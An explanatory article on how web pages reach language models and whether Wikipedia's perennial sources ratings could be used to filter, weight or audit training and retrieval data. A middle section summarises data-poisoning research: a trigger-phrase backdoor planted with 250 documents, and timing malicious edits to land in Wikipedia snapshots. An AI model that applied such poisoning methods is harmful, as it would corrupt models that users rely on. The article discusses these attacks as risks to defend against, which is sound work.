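# Using Wikipedia's source ratings to protect AI training and retrieval data

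## How sources reach a language model and how Wikipedia is run

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a body of text written by other people, called the training corpus. Many models also look up web pages while they answer a question. In both cases, someone who can put pages on the web has some chance of changing the model's answers. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and run, has faced a similar problem since 2001, because anyone can edit it and many people want it to cite their own websites. Its editors argue in public about which publishers deserve trust and record the verdicts. The best-known record is the perennial sources list, a table of publishers whose reliability editors keep disputing. Editors also look for people who secretly run several accounts. Whether AI developers can use those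 verdicts and methods depends on how pages get into a model and who makes which decisions at Wikipedia.

### From a web page to a training corpus

For example, a little-known news site might falsely report that a health minister resigned over a bribe. One route from that report to a model begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds.

The best-known public collection of such pages is Common Crawl, a free archive that a nonprofit of the same name has built since 2008. The nonprofit publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's link structure, so the article about the minister is more likely to be included if well-connected sites link to it. Nobody can alter the raw archive files afterwards, so if the news site corrects its story a week later, the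 false version stays in the archive.

AI developers train on filtered versions of Common Crawl because the archive itself is, as the Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes it, deliberately uncurated. The foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on such versions, a figure Common Crawl cites. Commercial labs now publish less about their data. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the archive's users. Common Crawl disputes parts of that investigation.

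The filtering is easiest to follow in *Olmo 3* (2025), because the Allen Institute for AI, which built the model, published its method. The developers started with 104 web crawls and cut them down in stages.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam and adult sites, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
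| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the training mix | 3.15 billion |

The article about the minister would probably survive most of this filtering. The blocklist of web addresses covers spam and adult content, and the one in *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus for languages other than English, also targets adult content. If the owner of the news site posted the same text on fifty domains, removing duplicates would leave one copy, but fifty reworded versions might well get through.

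A small model called a content-quality classifier then scores the text of each page. The Olmo developers trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web pages from chatbot conversations and answers on a forum where people explain things simply. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a good explanation, not that its claims are true, and a fluent fabrication can score well. The developers then sorted all pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and used the tiers to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. None of these steps uses the publisher's record for accuracy.

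### From a search index to an answer

The other route is retrieval, in which a system looks up documents when answering a question and gives them to the model. A search engine crawls the article and adds it to its index. Later, a user asks a chatbot why the health minister resigned.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model searches the web. The model writes a search query if the question seems to need current information. Anthropic's system runs the search and returns results, each with an address, a title, the page's age and its content. In newer versions, the model can write a short program that discards irrelevant results before the rest enter its context, the text it works from. The model may search again before it writes an answer with citations. Searching doesn't change the model itself, so an article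 used in one answer affects another only if a later search returns it again.

A developer can attach to each request either a list of domains to block or a list of the only domains to allow. Once the news site is on the blocklist, the next answer won't use it. A very long list can make the request fail, so a developer may not be able to block thousands of rejected publishers this way. The bribe story can also still come in from another site that has repeated it.

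### Why trained-in material is hard to remove

During training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that its next predictions improve a little. After trillions of words, whatever the article contributed is spread across those numbers and mixed with the contributions of everything else, so there is no list from which an engineer could delete an entry for the minister.

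The straightforward remedy is to remove the document from the corpus and retrain from scratch. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3*, one full run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. That model is small compared with the leading commercial ones. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to remove material, calls retraining computationally infeasible in most cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "unlearning" ought to mean, adds that developers may no longer have the original training pipeline or detailed records of where the data came from.

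Machine unlearning methods take less computation than retraining and try to adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain documents. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They planted corrupted samples in the training data of image classifiers and language models, then ran each method with a complete list of those samples. No method undid every type of attack. A real developer would seldom have the complete list, and Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that without it even retraining fails, because the undiscovered samples corrupt the model again.

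Researchers call it poisoning when someone deliberately places material in a corpus to change how a model behaves when it trains on that corpus or retrieves from it. The case that worries people most is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is easy to measure, but it is very different from getting a model to repeat a false claim about a bribe.

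An attacker can use Wikipedia itself to put bad text into a model's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that the official snapshots of Wikipedia, which developers download for training, copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out to the minute when an article would be copied and make a bad edit just before. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot would still contain the bad version. Editors' corrections therefore protect a model only if they reach the copy that the developer uses. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the weakness and proposed randomising the order or holding edits back long enough for trusted editors to undo the bad ones.

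### What a developer can do with a judgment about a publisher

If a developer learns, from Wikipedia or elsewhere, that the news site in the example invents stories, they can filter the site, which means excluding its pages from the corpus or from search results. They can also weight sources, either keeping the site's pages but making them count for less, or making better publishers' pages count for more. In training, a source's weight can simply be the number of times each of its documents appears, so a weight of 0 is the same as a filter. *Olmo 3* gives an example of both, removing the worst 40% of pages on a topic and including the best 5% seven times. Those weights depend on how the text scored, but a reliability label, which is a verdict on a publisher, could be used to set weights in the same way.

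The remaining use is auditing, which means looking for what got in. An auditor might search a finished corpus for every page from the site, or check a chatbot's citations to see how often its answers rely on the site. Auditing removes nothing by itself, but Schoepf and Foster's point about undiscovered samples shows why it is useful, since a developer cannot remove what nobody has found. Auditing is also much easier for retrieval, where Anthropic's tool attaches the page's address and up to 150 characters of the cited passage to each citation. When a model answers from its training alone, there is no comparable way to trace a sentence to its source.

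All of these uses rely on judgments about publishers rather than individual claims. A careful newspaper gets some stories wrong, and a site that invents scandals may still print the correct football scores. A developer can use a reliability label to estimate how likely a page is to be accurate before anyone has checked it, but a filter built on labels will remove some true statements and let in some false ones, however good the labels are.

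Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add a claim without such a source, even if they are certain it is true. The rule suits an encyclopedia written by strangers because nobody has to take an editor's word for anything. It also means that Wikipedia judges publishers by whether articles may cite them, which is somewhat different from a developer judging whether text is suitable for training a model.

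### Who decides what on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own rules, officers and disputes. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, note that norms and content vary between editions, so a decision by editors on English Wikipedia does not bind the French or the Croatian edition. The rest of this section describes the English edition.

Wikipedia's editors (anyone who edits the site) decide by consensus what articles say and which sources they may cite. Those who care about a question discuss it until one position clearly has better support under the site's policies, and the outcome is not supposed to depend on a vote count. Besides verifiability, the main policies are a neutral point of view (fair representation of the significant views on a subject) and no original research (no conclusions that go beyond the reliable sources).

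Administrators are experienced editors to whom the community has given extra tools. English Wikipedia has roughly 800 of them. They can delete pages, lock pages against editing and block accounts, but their opinion on a source is supposed to carry no more weight than anyone else's. Checkusers, a much smaller group, can inspect technical records such as the IP addresses behind an account. They do this mainly in sockpuppet investigations, which check whether one person is running several accounts. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of about 15 editors elected by other editors, issues binding rulings on disputes the community cannot resolve. It rules on people's conduct and leaves article content to the editors.

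The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers and employs staff, but it does not write the articles or rate the publishers. It can ban people from all its sites, and in 2021 it banned seven users after investigating a group active on Chinese Wikipedia. Such interventions matter because the rules of each edition are otherwise enforced by its own editors.

### How AI developers use Wikipedia's text

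AI developers already depend on these volunteers for text. English Wikipedia supplied most of the training data for BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and Johnson and colleagues report that developers of much larger models still often give Wikipedia heavy weight. They also find Wikipedia material in later stages of development, including the tasks used to teach models to answer questions and the tests used to measure their performance. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers of the Foundation's commercial data service, which sells hourly snapshots and a live stream of changes.

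Wikipedia's share of the training data can be much smaller than this prominence suggests. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the main training mix for *Olmo 3*, compared with 76.1% for Common Crawl. In a later and much shorter training stage, questions and answers that another model had generated from Wikipedia passages made up 3% of the mix. Even a developer who trusts Wikipedia completely therefore trains mostly on pages from elsewhere. Wikipedia's text doesn't help in judging those pages, but its editors' opinions of the publishers might.

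People disagree about whether developers should use Wikipedia's source ratings. Supporters say developers should filter, weight and audit their sources with the ratings because they are public, openly debated and independent of the AI companies. Others would judge each document by its text, because most of the web has no rating and a single publisher can produce both good and bad pages. Critics of Wikipedia say its editors are too few, too slanted in their views and too easy for an organised faction to capture to decide what AI systems learn.

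## The case for using Wikipedia editors' source ratings

Wikipedia's editors have already gathered examples of errors and fabrications by the publishers they argue about most, and content-quality classifiers don't use this information. Supporters of the ratings think developers should use the editors' work because repeating it would be slow, and if a company repeated it in private, everyone else would have to trust that company's judgment.

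The argument for using the ratings is strongest where someone is trying to deceive the developer. The owner of a propaganda site can have a language model rewrite every article to get past a classifier that judges the text, but changing the site's record is much harder. The owner can still move to a new domain, and the ratings won't help until editors notice it.

Outside ratings also reduce a conflict of interest. Newspapers investigate AI companies, and some sue them, so a company that quietly lowered a newspaper's rating would have trouble showing that accuracy was its reason. If it followed the public ratings of Wikipedia's editors instead, anyone could check its decision against theirs.

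### From a dispute to a verdict

The process usually starts when editors keep having the same argument. The best-known case is the Daily Mail, a British tabloid. *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* (Mayhew, 2017) quotes a Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson who said that editors had been discussing the paper's reliability since at least early 2015. The spokesperson said editors look at the article, its writer and its publisher, and treat published corrections as a sign that a news organisation checks its facts.

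Editors take arguments about sources to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page with searchable archives where anyone can ask whether a source is reliable enough. If the same publisher is discussed repeatedly, an editor can open a request for comment, a public discussion that ends with a written finding. Under guidance on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard, these discussions have no fixed length, but they typically run for at least seven days and are ready to close after 30.

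In January 2017 an editor with the pseudonym Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment on whether to prohibit the Daily Mail as a source. Under the proposal, editors could cite the paper only if they showed a need to use it instead of another source. Mayhew counted 58 of 84 editors in favour.

Supporters of the ban posted links to stories they considered false. One supporter, quoted in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, accused the newspaper of making up quotes and doctoring pictures. This editor would not trust it even for sports scores, because another source would also report anything that really happened. An opponent thought nothing could justify a blanket ban on a mass-circulation newspaper that would sometimes be a suitable source, and blamed the trouble on editors who did not know how to choose sources.

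One or more uninvolved editors then close the discussion. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, closers may decide whether a borderline discussion reached consensus and how much weight an argument deserves. They may not substitute their own opinion of the right outcome, and the discussion has to justify their finding.

In a finding published on 8 February 2017, the closers called the Daily Mail "generally unreliable" and generally prohibited its use as a reference, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". They based this on its reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication" (CNN, 2017). They told editors who found the paper reliable on some subjects that better sources should exist for those subjects and could be used instead (BetaNews, *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*). They also recorded the view that the paper may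 have been more reliable in the past.

The Mail's owners called the decision politically motivated. They pointed out that the Daily Mail and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, while the press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. That is a fair challenge to a case based on examples, which can show that a newspaper is willing to fabricate but not how often it does. Upheld complaints don't give an error rate either, because a regulator rules only on the complaints it receives.

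After the vote, Hillbillyholiday told a colleague, apparently half in jest, that they were beginning to regret using "Mail-style tactics" of sensationalism and misrepresenting sources. A decision that depended on one persuasive editor would be a poor guide, but editors challenged this one in a second request for comment and upheld it in 2019.

Wikipedia editors created the perennial sources list in 2018, partly to avoid repeating the same arguments. According to the list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*), a publisher generally qualifies after two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment on the reliable sources noticeboard. A discussion can count as significant if only two people comment on the publisher's reliability, as long as its name is in the heading. In 2019, an editor on the noticeboard counted 37 linked discussions of the Daily Mail (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive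 280*). Two publishers with the same label can therefore have received very different amounts of scrutiny, but the list links to the discussions, so a developer can check.

### What the labels mean

Editors give each publisher on the list one of five labels. The definitions and most of the examples below come from the May 2024 version of the list.

| Label | Editors' judgment | Use in articles | Example |
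|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The publisher has a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors in its areas of expertise | Editors may normally cite it, and need strong arguments to exclude it entirely | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus, or marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or trust the publisher only in some circumstances | Editors decide case by case | AskMen |
| Generally unreliable | The publisher is questionable in most cases, for example because it checks facts poorly or prints users' contributions | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | Antiwar.com |
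| Deprecated | A request for comment produced a consensus to reject the publisher | Editors generally may not cite it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | Daily Mail |
| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused links to the site, usually by spamming them | The software refuses to save a link unless editors have approved an exception | City-Data |

Wikipedia's software helps enforce the two lowest labels. Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources describes the typical process. A program called XLinkBot automatically removes links to the source added by unregistered users or accounts less than seven days old. More established editors see a warning and can cancel the edit or continue. The software tags edits that trigger the warning so they are easy to find later. Blacklisting is a separate mechanism, and a source can be both deprecated and blacklisted.

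Deprecating a source does not remove existing citations to it. The editors who closed the Daily Mail discussion asked volunteers to review several thousand existing citations to the newspaper and replace them where appropriate, according to Nieman Lab. Some editors objected when newspapers called the decision a "ban", TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) reported in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Editors may still cite a deprecated newspaper in some cases, such as for what the newspaper itself has said.

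A rating can also apply to only some of the topics a publisher covers. Editors rate Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency generally unreliable on controversial subjects and international politics, but they could not agree about it on general topics. They consider Ars Technica generally reliable for science and technology. Medical claims need stronger sources than routine claims, so a good general newspaper may not be enough for an article about a drug.

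Editors also rate some sources differently by publication date. They deprecated the Russian news site Lenta.ru only for material from 12 March 2014 onwards and have no consensus on its earlier work. They divide the technology site CNET's articles into three periods. They trust articles from before October 2020, when Red Ventures was acquiring the site, and have no consensus on the next two years. They have rated CNET generally unreliable since November 2022 because it began publishing AI-written articles full of errors. A single score for the whole domain would either exclude articles from CNET's reliable period or include those from its unreliable one.

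### What a developer could copy

A developer could store each verdict as a row in a table, with the domain, the label, the subjects and dates it covers, the date of the decision and a link to the discussion. Before including a page, the system would look for the row that matched its publisher, subject and date. *Olmo 3* already sorted its pages into 24 topics, so a rule for international politics alone is plausible. Dates would take more work, because a crawl records when the crawler saved a page, but Lenta.ru's label depends on when the site published it.

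The link to the discussion may be the most valuable entry in the row, because editors reject publishers for different reasons. They deprecated the Chinese newspaper Global Times after near-unanimous agreement that it publishes fabrications and propaganda. They deprecated News Break, which republishes snippets of other outlets' stories, because they preferred the original articles. They reject Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, because it is written by its users, as Wikipedia is. A developer worried about planted propaganda might exclude Global Times, treat News Break as a source of duplicates, and decide separately about user-written sites.

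Graded labels let a developer treat a source as something between trusted and excluded. Slate's *Wikipedia’s Daily Mail Ban Is a Welcome Rebuke to Terrible Journalism* (2017) supports the ban but raises the concern that bans are binary while credibility lies on a spectrum. The list's grades partly address this concern. A developer could include a generally reliable publisher's pages twice in the training corpus, a marginally reliable publisher's pages once and a deprecated publisher's pages not at all. Wikipedia's editors have never agreed on such weights, so the developer would have to choose them and test whether they improved the model.

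The labels also don't form a single scale from reliable to unreliable, because editors usually blacklist a site for spam rather than inaccuracy. A record of people repeatedly planting links to a site could be more useful for preventing poisoning than a record of careless reporting, but a developer who looked only for inaccurate publishers might ignore the blacklist.

Editors' decisions are dated, which makes it easier to find ratings that need another look. Editors mark an entry as stale when nobody has discussed the publisher on the noticeboard for four calendar years. They generally keep applying the old rating unless they have reason to think things have changed. If a publisher changes, the new rating doesn't apply to what it published before the change. A developer could keep the history of each rating and show which version it used for a particular model.

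Anyone with new evidence or a new argument can reopen a rating, but the finding of a request for comment normally stands until another request overturns it. Editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a strong and recent finding as disruptive. These rules protect findings from people who just keep complaining, while still letting editors correct mistakes.

Wikipedia's editors corrected their rating of the television channel 112 Ukraine. They had deprecated and blacklisted it after a 2019 discussion of a large group of outlets that they associated with Russian disinformation. In 2020 somebody noticed that participants had never discussed this channel specifically. Editors discussed it again and roughly agreed that it was generally unreliable, but they found no consensus for deprecating or blacklisting it, so they reversed the blacklisting. A developer who had copied the original verdict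 and never updated it would have kept an error that Wikipedia had fixed.

Copying the editors' procedure for rating sources is safer than copying their list once. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, stress that the list summarises current consensus and doesn't produce inflexible rulings. They explain that editors distinguish a biased source, which represents a particular viewpoint, from an unreliable one, which misrepresents facts. A government website may be biased and still be an excellent source for the government's position. The Times accused editors of ignoring this distinction and punishing the Daily Mail for its opinions, and critics have since accused the whole list of political bias.

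Editors designed the labels for choosing Wikipedia's sources, so a low rating doesn't always mean a source is bad training data. They rate the scientific repository arXiv "generally unreliable" because researchers can post papers there before peer review, though they make an exception for established experts. Much of arXiv's content is excellent material for training a model to understand mathematics or physics, and a developer who removed everything below "marginally reliable" would lose it. Removing only sources with the two lowest labels would keep arXiv but let more bad publishers through.

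Excluding even the lowest-rated sources can lose accurate information. How much is lost depends on whether a better source exists, as the closers argue it will. For national news this is plausible. If the Daily Mail correctly reports an election result, a model can learn it from hundreds of other pages. The argument is weaker in a data void, a subject on which few credible pages exist. The rejected publisher may be the only one to have covered a true event, in which case excluding it leaves the model with no information about that event. Wikipedia can accept that loss because an encyclopedia can leave an event out, but a chatbot asked about the event still has to respond, though it could say that it found no reliable source.

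### Whether editors acted on the labels

A public rating does Wikipedia limited good if people keep citing the publisher. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) is the main historical test of whether they do. Three of the seven researchers worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. Of the 356 domains on the list in September 2021, the researchers focused on the 54 that editors had rejected most firmly (36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted). They measured coverage, the share of English Wikipedia articles that cited at least one domain from a list, before 2018 and in March 2022. For comparison, they did the same for three outside lists of unreliable sites.

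| List | Domains | Coverage before 2018 | Coverage in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perennial sources, all labels | 356 | 17.4% | 20.1% |
| Perennial sources, deprecated or blacklisted | 54 | 0.95% | 0.17% |
| Melissa Zimdars's list of false, misleading and satirical news sites | 791 | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Daily Dot's list | 175 | below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Snopes' list | 25 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

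The share of articles citing the rejected domains fell by more than a factor of five, to 0.17%. That is about 11,000 of English Wikipedia's nearly 6.5 million articles, compared with more than 61,000 at the old rate. Growth can't explain much of the drop, because if no one had removed a citation, the encyclopedia would have had to become more than five times larger in about four years.

Before the editors' list existed, its 54 rejected domains also appeared in more articles than the 791 on Zimdars's list. This supports the idea that editors spend their time on publishers that people cite, whereas an outsider can easily compile hundreds of bad websites that few people cite.

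Baigutanova and colleagues also tracked articles over time with a measure called reference risk:

$$RR = \frac{x}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in a version of an article and $x$ is the number that point to a deprecated or blacklisted source. An article with 40 citations, 2 of them to such sources, has a reference risk of 2/40, or 0.05. If an editor replaces one of the two with a better source, the risk falls to 1/40, or 0.025.

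It would also fall to 0.025 (2/80) if editors left both bad citations in place and added 40 good ones. Editors were adding citations throughout the period, and the share of sentences that needed a citation and lacked one fell by about 20 percentage points between 2010 and 2020. Some of any historical fall in risk could therefore come from editors adding good citations rather than removing bad ones.

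The measure also misses some bad sourcing. An article has a risk of zero if it cites only "generally unreliable" sources, or if it cites excellent newspapers for things they never reported. Baigutanova and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because the list includes only a small fraction of the potentially unreliable sources.

They calculated the risk for the edit histories of 20,000 randomly chosen articles and the 10,000 most-viewed ones. The average stayed below 1% throughout the decade, and a risk of 5% would have been unusually high for an article.

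The most direct evidence comes from the lifespan of citations, the time between an editor adding one and someone removing it. For each rejected source, the researchers compared the year before its listing with the year after. The median lifespan fell from 146 days to 45. Some citations still lasted a long time, and the time by which three-quarters had been removed fell only from 248 days to 176. Citations that nobody has removed have no lifespan, so these figures measure how quickly editors removed citations, not what share they removed.

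### How much of the change the list caused

The study is observational. Editors didn't randomly choose which publishers to list, and they often listed one because they had been fighting about it. People who follow a long public argument about a publisher learn that it has problems, and some will start deleting citations to it whether or not it is ever listed. The argument could therefore have caused both the listing and the faster removals.

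The timing partly supports this explanation. In the random articles, reference risk began to fall in 2018, when the list appeared. In the most-viewed articles, it began to fall in 2016, before both the list and the Daily Mail decision. The earlier start fits editors' description of deprecation as formal recognition of a status that a source already had under Wikipedia's ordinary rules. On this view, the list partly recorded a change already under way.

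Editors of popular articles may have needed the list less. Reference risk was much more likely to fall over the decade in popular articles than in random ones (odds ratio 9.61). Many editors visit a popular page, and one of them will probably recognise a bad source without looking it up. In a neglected article, the only protection may be a warning that appears as someone adds the citation. That would explain why risk in the random articles started to fall only in 2018, although the study didn't test this.

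Zimdars's list serves as a rough comparison group. If editors had become stricter about every source, coverage of those 791 domains should have fallen too, but it stayed at 0.65%. This is good evidence that the change was specific to publishers editors had judged. It doesn't show whether the label or the argument that produced it caused the change, because editors had mostly not been arguing about the sites on Zimdars's list. The Daily Dot figures are also hard to interpret because the table gives only upper limits. A change from "below 0.1%" to "below 0.001%" is consistent with a large fall in citations to sites on an outside list, though coverage was so low to begin with that such a fall may mean little.

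A better comparison would use close decisions. Researchers could compare publishers that editors narrowly deprecated with publishers, such as 112 Ukraine, that editors proposed to deprecate but did not. Editors would have publicly debated both groups, so a difference in how long their citations survived would be easier to attribute to the label.

Even then, the label's effect would be hard to separate from that of its enforcement, because deprecation typically brings warnings and automatic reversals. If the warnings caused most of the effect, a developer who published a table of ratings without building them into the training or search system shouldn't expect much to change.

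Baigutanova and colleagues left the Daily Mail and The Sun, another British tabloid, out of their main analysis because editors had discussed the status of both many times. This omission is serious because the Daily Mail was the first source that editors deprecated, it had thousands of citations to clean up, and editors had upheld the decision in 2019. The researchers included both tabloids in an appendix, where citations to them mostly had long lifespans. The threefold reduction therefore leaves out two of the hardest cases, and a developer should expect a verdict to have less effect when many people like a publisher and have already cited it widely.

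The study also found some evidence that people learn about bad sources from one another. The researchers matched edits by newcomers who had previously edited an article on the same day as an experienced editor with edits by comparable newcomers who had not. In the random articles, later edits by newcomers without that contact raised reference risk by 0.004 on average, while the average change for the others was 0.000. In popular articles, the two averages were the same to three decimal places. The effect is small, and the two groups of newcomers may differ in ways the matching didn't account for, but it suggests that editors learn some of what they know about sources by working together as well as from the list.

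The article measurements end in 2022. In their October 2025 paper, Johnson, Liou and colleagues still relied on this study for the threefold figure instead of reporting a new measurement. Wikipedia's editors have changed many ratings since 2022, and AI-generated websites have become much more common, so editors could now be removing rejected sources much faster or slower.

All of these results concern whether editors followed their own ratings. Because the list defines which citations count as risky, reference risk would have fallen just as much if editors had deprecated an honest newspaper and then removed every link to it. Testing whether the ratings are accurate would require fact-checkers who didn't know them to check a sample of claims from publishers with each rating. The share of false claims could then be compared across ratings.

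## The case for judging documents instead of publishers

Most developers of large training corpora rely on content-quality classifiers, which score the text of each page regardless of who published it, and don't rate publishers at all. *Olmo 3* takes this approach. The case for it is mostly practical. There are too many websites for anyone to rate by hand, and good and bad publishers alike print pages of mixed quality.

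*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found 532,628 hosts (roughly, websites) with at least three pages each in about 0.25% of the files from one Common Crawl archive. The perennial sources list rates a few hundred much-cited publishers. It covers more pages than its length suggests, but nearly every site on the web has no rating.

Ostendorff then scored the pages with ten classifiers and split the variation in scores into two parts:

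$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variation between hosts, and the denominator adds the variation among pages on the same host. The result would be 1 if all of a site's pages scored the same, and 0 if knowing the site gave no clue to the score. It was between 0.43 and 0.62, depending on the classifier, so even a perfect rating of every website would miss about half of what these classifiers measure. The other half does depend on the site, and a machine can estimate it from three sampled pages, whose scores predicted the quality of the host's remaining pages fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53). However, these classifiers score how useful a text looks for training, and accuracy might vary more or less within a site.

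### How a program learns to score a page

The developer starts with two piles of text. The positive examples are the kind of writing the developer wants more of, and the negative examples are usually random web pages. In the simplest design, the program counts the words or short phrases on a page and learns a weight for each:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

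Here $x_1$ is how often the first word appears, $w_1$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the positive pile and lowers the others. A sum of 2 in the inner brackets gives a page a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The developer picks a cut-off and discards pages that score below it.

The program learns whatever distinguishes one pile from the other, so its results depend almost entirely on the choice of positive examples. For GPT-3, a 2020 model, OpenAI's positive examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter with an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages. The ninth most common site in that copy, with 58,000 pages, was the Daily Mail, so the examples of good writing came partly from a newspaper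 that Wikipedia's editors had deprecated.

### Using the pages that Wikipedia cites

One early filter did draw on Wikipedia editors' choices of sources. For Meta's first LLaMA model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell pages cited in Wikipedia articles from random pages, and discarded every page it didn't classify as a cited one. They applied the filter to the Common Crawl text that made up 67% of the training mix, but their paper, *LLaMA*, describes it in a single sentence.

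In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) had to work out the remaining details when they built an open copy of the LLaMA corpus in 2023. They extracted 38 million web addresses from an April 2023 snapshot of English Wikipedia, crawled 300,000 of the pages, and trained a classifier on single words. They discarded every document that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as LLaMA had used. Matching the amount of text is a reasonable way to copy a corpus, but it does little to establish which scores separate good pages from bad ones.

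The filter combined judgments about publishers and documents. Its positive examples were pages that Wikipedia editors had thought worth citing, and by then few articles still cited deprecated or blacklisted sites. After training, though, the classifier scored each page by its words, regardless of who published it. It could reject a page that Wikipedia cites if the wording was unusual, and accept an invented news report if it used the vocabulary of news. A classifier that only counts single words gives the same score to "the minister accused the editor" and "the editor accused the minister".

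In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose websites such filters keep. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from that page, and paired it with a random page from the same site. They ran ten filters on the random pages, including a reconstruction of the Wikipedia-references classifier. They simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that removes only the bottom 10%. If topic and occupation made no difference, the strict filter would keep 10% of each group's pages and the lenient one would remove 10%.

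| Kept by the strict filter | Share | Removed by the lenient filter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and media sites | 28% | Blogs | 21% |
| Club and membership sites | 23% | Furniture and jewellery sites | 20% |
| Correspondents | 32% | Quilters | 25% |
| Historians | 30% | Home inspectors | 24% |

These results are for the Wikipedia-references classifier alone. The classifier works partly as a topic filter, because Wikipedia cites a lot of news and little about quilting. A developer who uses it loses some of what quilters and home inspectors know. It also favors fabrications that look like journalism, as the false report about the health minister would.

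Lucy and colleagues also found that several filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Pages from Asia tended to score low too, partly because programs that detect English missed English text with foreign names in it. The researchers tested each filter separately and trained no models, so their results show what filters remove from a corpus but not how that changes a model.

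### From Wikipedia's citations to school lessons

Later filters replaced Wikipedia's citations with scores from a large language model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with FineWeb, a cleaned selection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. They used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A page earned points for covering school subjects, being coherent and suiting pupils up to about middle-school age, but no criterion covered whether its claims were true.

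Having a large model score everything would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling only the pages that survived this filter would cost about $46 million. Penedo and colleagues instead trained a small model to imitate Llama's scores. On 50,000 pages held back for testing, it was fairly good at identifying those Llama had scored 3 or higher, with an F1 score of 82% (a measure that accounts for both missed pages and false alarms). They kept only the pages that the small model scored 3 or higher, which cut the corpus to 1.3 trillion tokens, and called the result FineWeb-Edu. A cut-off of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb.

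The filter improved test scores. Penedo and colleagues trained two otherwise identical small models, one on each corpus. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the other model. On ARC, a test of school science, it scored 57% compared with 46%. The filtered corpus also had a larger share of pages on education and history, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

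*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of filters. The researchers built a pool of 200 billion documents, filtered it in different ways, trained the same model on each result and scored the models on 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The best filter was a simple word-and-phrase classifier that kept the top 10% of pages. Its positive examples were instructions with model answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, the same kinds that *Olmo 3* later used. A model trained on its selection scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the positive examples were Wikipedia articles.

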